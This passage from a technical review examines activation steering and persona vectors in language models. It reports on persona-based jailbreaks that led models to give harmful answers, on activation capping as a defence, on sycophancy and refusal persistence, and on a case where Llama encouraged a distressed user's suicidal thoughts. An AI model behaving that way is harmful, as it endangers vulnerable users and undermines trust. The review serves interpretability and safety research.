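If a = 1, k = b = 0 and D(m) = 1 / (1 + m²/9), the log odds are 0.9 at m = 1, 1.5 at m = 3 and 0.9 again at m = 9. As m grows further, they approach 0, which is a probability of 50 percent. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that this decay happens because strong steering pushes activations away from the region the later layers learned to handle. The fits are close, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 would be perfect), but they only modestly support that explanation because the full formula has nine adjustable numbers.

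A model's response to steering can be predictable but weak. On the psychopathy questionnaire, the difference-in-means vector raised accuracy from 50 percent to only 53 percent in Gemma and 55 percent in Qwen, while vectors trained for the task reached 88 to 99 percent.

### Averages and individual prompts

The formula describes averages over 100 sequences, which may not resemble any single sequence. If each sequence jumped from 0 to 100 percent, but the jumps came at many different numbers of demonstrations, the average would still rise smoothly. A good fit to the average therefore cannot show how gradually a model changes its answer in a particular conversation.

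Averaging probabilities across prompts can also hide additivity. If two prompts have log odds of −2 and 2, their average probability is 50 percent. Steering that adds 2 to each gives log odds of 0 and 4, for an average probability of 74 percent, which corresponds to log odds of only 1.05. The fitted value of a may therefore understate how strongly steering affects each prompt.

Counting demonstrations also makes sense only when they are similar. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the belief interpretation to ordinary stories by asking a model to rate six emotions after every sentence. They say that evidence from free text accumulates too irregularly to model directly in the same way. One sentence can reverse the mood of a story, so the number of sentences is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

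### Beliefs with more than two values

The main experiments treat a persona as either present or absent. The preprint *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, uses a concept that can vary continuously. Llama-3.2-1B read numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution.

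As the mean of the numbers rose from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a curve. A difference-in-means vector moves activations in a straight line, so it takes them off the curve. For example, if the activations for low, middle and high means were (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), steering halfway from low to high would end at (0, 0) instead of (0, 1). When Sarfati and colleagues steered predictions from 300 towards 700, the mean passed through 500 as intended, but the spread became much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its correct value. A vector can thus move one part of a belief predictably while distorting another, and a yes-or-no questionnaire would not detect the distortion. The task is artificial and the model very small, so it is unclear how often this happens with personas.

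### Failures of the vectors themselves

Steering typically had a clear effect at only one or a few layers. The formula predicts what happens once someone has found a good layer, but not which layer that will be. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found no clear effect at all in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that these models may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that the steering vectors were poor. The formula can fit such a case with *a* = 0 whichever explanation is right, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

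Another result is harder to reconcile with a single belief direction. For one trait in Llama, the authors also computed vectors from questions that followed several demonstrations. When all vectors were rescaled to equal length, these had a weaker effect than vectors computed without demonstrations. Adding a single demonstration also sharply reduced the cosine similarity to the original vector. The authors call the finding counterintuitive and do not explain it. One possibility is that, after several consistent answers, the contrast between "yes" and "no" also reflects whether the new answer continues the pattern, which would add components unrelated to the persona.

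### Predicting behaviour without beliefs

The formula is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with m and N^(1−α) as its inputs. Researchers could fit it and make the same predictions without using the belief interpretation.

The readout may be a simpler explanation for the proportional effect of steering. If steering adds m v to the last layer's activation, and we ignore rescaling, each token's score changes by m times a fixed number. The log odds between "yes" and "no" are the difference between their scores, so they also change in proportion to m. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the same kind of response in a simplified model without assuming any beliefs. In the experiments, the vector is added at a middle layer and passes through many nonlinear steps, so the nearly linear response is still informative, but it isn't specific to beliefs.

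Several formulas also fit the effect of demonstrations about equally well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with three others on seven models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and the Bayesian formula's was 0.163. They concluded that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but does not prove it.

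Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) went further in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and rejected the hypothesis for the models they tested. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely each one is. If a learner gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and would raise it to 70 after seeing a "yes", it must lower it to 45 after a "no". They report violations in three experiments. These violations count against reading the formula of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues as a description of exact Bayesian inference, though they don't necessarily make the formula less accurate.

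The division between prior and evidence is also partly terminological. A constant added to the log odds could represent either a different prior or a fixed amount of extra evidence before the first demonstration. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for every number of demonstrations N.

Testing whether demonstrations and steering share a representation would require evidence from the activations. If both act through one belief direction at the steered layer, demonstrations should increase the activation's projection onto that direction in proportion to N^(1−α). In the example, 16 demonstrations should increase the projection as much as steering at m = 4. The rest of the activation could still differ greatly between the two methods, so the total distances that Mishra and colleagues measured cannot show whether they share this direction.

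## Predicting behaviour from the activations a prompt produces

A researcher can measure an activation's projection onto a direction before the model writes its first word. If the projection predicts the answer, a developer could use it to compare draft prompts or to stop a bad response before it starts. Similar measurements might predict whether a steering vector will work. Both kinds of prediction have some support, but many of the reported correlations are calculated across very different prompts or behaviours. Telling those apart is much easier than predicting which of two similar prompts will do better.

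### Persona vectors and pooled correlations

A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as sycophancy. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It uses five instructions that encourage the trait, five that elicit its opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or show too little of the intended trait. The remaining answers form the two contrasting sets.

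The averages can cover the answer's tokens, the prompt's tokens or only the last prompt token. For a forecast, it is natural to measure the projection at the last prompt token, because the model computes the first token of its answer from that activation.

The recipe for extracting a persona vector needs answers that show the trait, so it fails if the model refuses to produce them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead.

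*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether projections follow the trait level specified in a system prompt. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait. The projections generally rose linearly with the level, although the relationship was weak for hallucination. This shows that projections reflect the prompt's instructions, but an instruction to flatter can change the projection without making the model flatter. Testing whether projections predict behaviour requires comparing them with the model's answers.

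Even a high correlation between projections and answer scores can mislead. Suppose three prompts in group A discourage flattery, with projections of 1, 2 and 3, and their answers score 10, 12 and 10 for flattery. Three prompts in group B encourage it, with projections of 7, 8 and 9 and scores of 80, 82 and 80. The correlation across all six prompts is about 0.96, but within each group it is zero.

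A straight line fitted to all six prompts rises by about 11 points of flattery for each unit of projection. It therefore predicts that rewording a group A prompt to move its projection from 1 to 3 would add about 22 points, but the rewording would not increase flattery at all. The projection only shows which group a prompt belongs to, and anyone can tell that by reading the prompt.

Demonstrations raise the same problem. If a study pools prompts that have no demonstrations with prompts that have twenty, the projection may only measure the number of demonstrations. Computing the correlation separately for each instruction or each number of demonstrations would show whether the activations help predict behaviour beyond what can already be told from the text.

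### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. The resulting role vectors form what they call a persona space. This space has few dimensions, with 4 to 19 directions accounting for 70 percent of the variation among roles. In ordinary chats, the directions of this space account for 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

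The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lie at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant lie at the other, near the model's default persona. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference in means pointing from the average role to the default assistant.

Other language models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, to test which conversations move a model along this axis. The tested models stayed close to the default persona in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI is self-aware, although nobody had asked them to play a role.

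Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on its previous position. An embedding of that message, a vector summarizing its meaning, predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. It predicted the change from the previous answer poorly, with an R² of 0.10. The word "drift" may therefore mislead, because it suggests that a model slides away gradually under its own momentum.

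This regression pooled all four domains, so part of its success may come from distinguishing coding requests from personal confessions. A conversation can also escalate without any momentum in the model, because the user's next message responds to what the model just wrote.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the projection predicts harmful answers. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The axis was better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones. Answers near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful ones, but further away the projection was less informative. For example, angel and demon are about equally far from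 the default persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

The role prompt remains in the conversation during the second turn, so it could be responsible for both the low projection and the harmful answer. An intervention can separate these possibilities. Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ, a method they call activation capping:

h → h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If v = (0, 1) and τ = 2, an activation of (3, 0.5) becomes (3, 2), while (3, 5) is unchanged. The minimum τ is fixed at about the typical value for the default assistant, whereas the thresholds in *DIAL* vary by token.

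Capping activations along the axis in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced the rate of harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent. The test used 1,100 of these jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. These results are good evidence that the position on the axis affects behaviour.

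Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded in at least 65 percent of attempts, so even a 60 percent reduction leaves about a quarter of attempts successful. The reduction could also be smaller for new attacks, because the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by trying many settings on the same tests. They then checked the chosen settings on several longer conversations. In one of these, Llama had ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

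The meaning of a direction can also change over a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along the same direction can then have very different effects at different points. The study examined directions for concepts such as factuality and ethics, and the Assistant Axis may be more stable. But Lu and colleagues set their minimum using answers to single questions, and the same value might not mean the same thing after fifteen turns.

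### Earlier answers and later ones

The model's own previous answers are another part of the context. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, measured whether a behaviour in one answer makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They studied hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Their measure of persistence is

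persistence = P(present, if present before) + P(absent, if absent before)

If a model refuses 70 percent of requests whatever it did before, its refusal rate after refusing and its compliance rate after complying add up to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If it refuses 90 percent of requests after refusing and complies with 67 percent after complying, the sum is 0.9 + 0.67 = 1.57.

Simhi and colleagues also recorded the activation of each answer's first token, at 85 percent of the network's depth. They measured the angle between the average activation for answers that showed the behaviour and the average for answers that didn't. The table gives both measures, averaged over the three models.

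| Behaviour | Dataset | Persistence | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 10.9° |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 11.1° |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 51.9° |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 42.3° |
| Sycophancy | User gives the right answer | 1.33 | 21.6° |
| Sycophancy | User gives a wrong answer | 1.14 | 24.8° |

Persistence and angle had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 model-dataset pairs. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, in which a wide angle between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave its current state.

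The correlation looks much like the one between groups A and B. Refusal is high on both measures and hallucination is low on both. Within each behaviour, the dataset with the larger angle has the lower persistence. Two of the three differences in persistence are too small to matter, and averaging over three models hides some detail. Still, the table shows no evidence that the angle predicts persistence once the behaviour is known.

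The order of the questions is a second problem. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. Two similar requests for dangerous information will often both deserve a refusal, which produces persistence even if the model's previous answer has no effect on its next one. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same, but persistence rose only slightly as the angle grew. They attribute this to the loss of coherence, but shuffling also separated similar questions, which would explain the result equally well.

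When the behaviour changed between turns, activations rotated by only 77 percent of the full angle on average. Simhi and colleagues suggest that the activation keeps a trace of the previous state. Similar questions could also explain the result. If two similar questions get different answers, both are probably borderline cases, so their activations would be close together even without such a trace.

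Simhi and colleagues ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B, holding the question fixed and varying what the model did just before it. Persistence was between 1.03 and 1.20. For the two refusal datasets it was 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main results. The comparison isn't exact, because the test used one model and only questions that had come up after both kinds of answer. The results suggest that earlier answers influence later ones, but much less than the main results imply.

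GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose activations are not public, had persistence values of 0.99 to 1.40 on hallucination and sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues take this as an initial sign that closed models may have similar traps. But a correlation that comes mainly from differences between behaviours cannot support an inference about another model's activations.

### Signals of instruction-following before the answer

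Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to predict whether the model would go on to follow the instruction in its prompt. Their paper, *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, was later published at ICLR 2025.

Using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model answered, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier was close to chance on types of instruction it had not seen.

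A classifier could predict well on new tasks but fail on new types of instruction if it only recognizes the type of instruction. Suppose a model follows 80 percent of instructions about keywords and 20 percent of instructions about length, and the test has equally many of each. A classifier that gives every keyword prompt the same high score and every length prompt the same low score reaches an AUROC of 0.80, although it cannot tell which prompts within a type the model will follow. It would do equally well on new tasks with these two types of instruction, but would have no basis for scoring a new type.

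The published success rates suggest this is a serious possibility. For Llama-2-7B, scoring each prompt by the success rate of its instruction type would give an AUROC of about 0.81, while the trained classifier reached 0.77. This comparison assumes that the classifier's AUROC was calculated over all instruction types together, which Heo and colleagues do not state.

The study also concluded that the predictive direction reflects the phrasing of a prompt more than the difficulty of the task or the instruction. If so, it could help a developer choose between two wordings of the same request. Differences between instruction types can't explain this result, because the evidence comes from a single type. But the phrasing test used only 20 prompts in two models, so it needs a larger replication. Moving activations along the direction improved compliance more than random changes did, without making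 the answers worse, so the direction has some influence on behaviour.

Such predictions are harder when a model reasons before it answers, probably because the answer then depends on a long text that is not yet written. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.64 in predicting whether the majority vote of five answers would be correct. A small neural network reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present in a nonlinear form. For predicting the exact success rate, however, the neural network lost even more accuracy than the linear method.

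The same study also trained classifiers on the prompt's words alone and on its length alone. Any forecast from activations should have to beat such controls, since a developer can count words without access to the model.

### Agreement and separation as predictors of steering

Predicting whether a steering vector will work is a somewhat different problem, because the researcher can first inspect the examples used to make it. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt and found that the behaviour being steered mattered more than the type of prompt. The vectors had very different directions, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets when tested on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent between sets.

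To explain these differences, they took each training question and subtracted the activation for the answer that does not show the behaviour from the activation for the answer that does. The steering vector is the average of these activation differences. Their first predictor is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector.

If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vector is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32. In the second case, most of each difference is perpendicular to the vector, so adding the vector reproduces little of the difference between the two answers to any one question.

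The second predictor is separation. Project all the activations onto the steering vector, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the means for answers with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ the standard deviations. Then

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

If two groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ falls to 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

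Higher agreement and better separation both predicted stronger steering with fewer reversals. The two measures correlated with each other, so they are not independent evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, adds that vectors for easily steered behaviours converge to their final direction with fewer training examples.

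The predictors rank behaviours but do not identify the individual questions on which steering will backfire. They come from one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and from vectors made by attaching different answers to the same question. It is untested whether they work equally well for vectors made from contrasting prompts.

Some related work suggests that the ranking may hold for other models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) compared several models and found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But it also found that vectors for several concepts stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

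Other predictors use the readout or the surroundings of the steering direction:

- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly the readout can recover a concept from activations at each layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, higher values predicted stronger steering. Steering worked only in late layers, which seems to conflict with the many successes at middle layers. The reason may be that this study tried to raise the probability of particular tokens, while most of the others steered broad traits.
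- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. How crowded a feature was by similar ones had a modest correlation with how easily it could steer the model, between about 0.1 and 0.5 in size. A third measure, how often features are active together, was not a reliable predictor.

### A check before steering

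The results of Braun and colleagues suggest a cheap check that requires no steering at first:

1. Collect a few hundred contrasting pairs and compute the vector from half of them. With 5 to 30 pairs, Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely. With 200 or more, repeated samples gave nearly identical vectors.
2. Measure agreement and separation on the other half, separately for each type of prompt.
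3. Steer a small set of new inputs at the intended strength and count how many move in the wrong direction.

Using separate halves matters because including a difference in an average inflates its cosine similarity with that average. The differences (2, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their mean, (1, 1). The similarity isn't inflated for held-out pairs, because they are not part of the average.

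If all the positive examples used to make a vector from prompts contain the same instruction, that instruction shifts every activation in much the same way. Agreement will then be high even if part of the shift has nothing to do with the behaviour. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that this common shift is usually the largest part of a prompt's effect. A neutral baseline removes some of it, and using several wordings of the instruction removes more.

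Low agreement on held-out pairs is a good reason to try a method with several directions, or simply a prompt. Even when agreement is high, the vector still needs testing. Braun and colleagues give no threshold that applies to every model, so a developer should compare the agreement with that for behaviours known to steer well in the same model.

A vector that passes all three steps has passed only for prompts like those in the test. Some of Tan and colleagues' vectors stopped working after reasonable changes in wording that ordinary users might make, and a long conversation can change what a direction represents. The check is therefore worth repeating on the kinds of prompt and lengths of conversation the system will handle.

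The evidence is even more limited for larger models. Lu and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only along one axis, and the agreement measure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves open whether its map of which traits can be steered transfers to other models or survives further fine-tuning. A developer who changes the model or trains it further has to extract the vectors and measure their agreement again.
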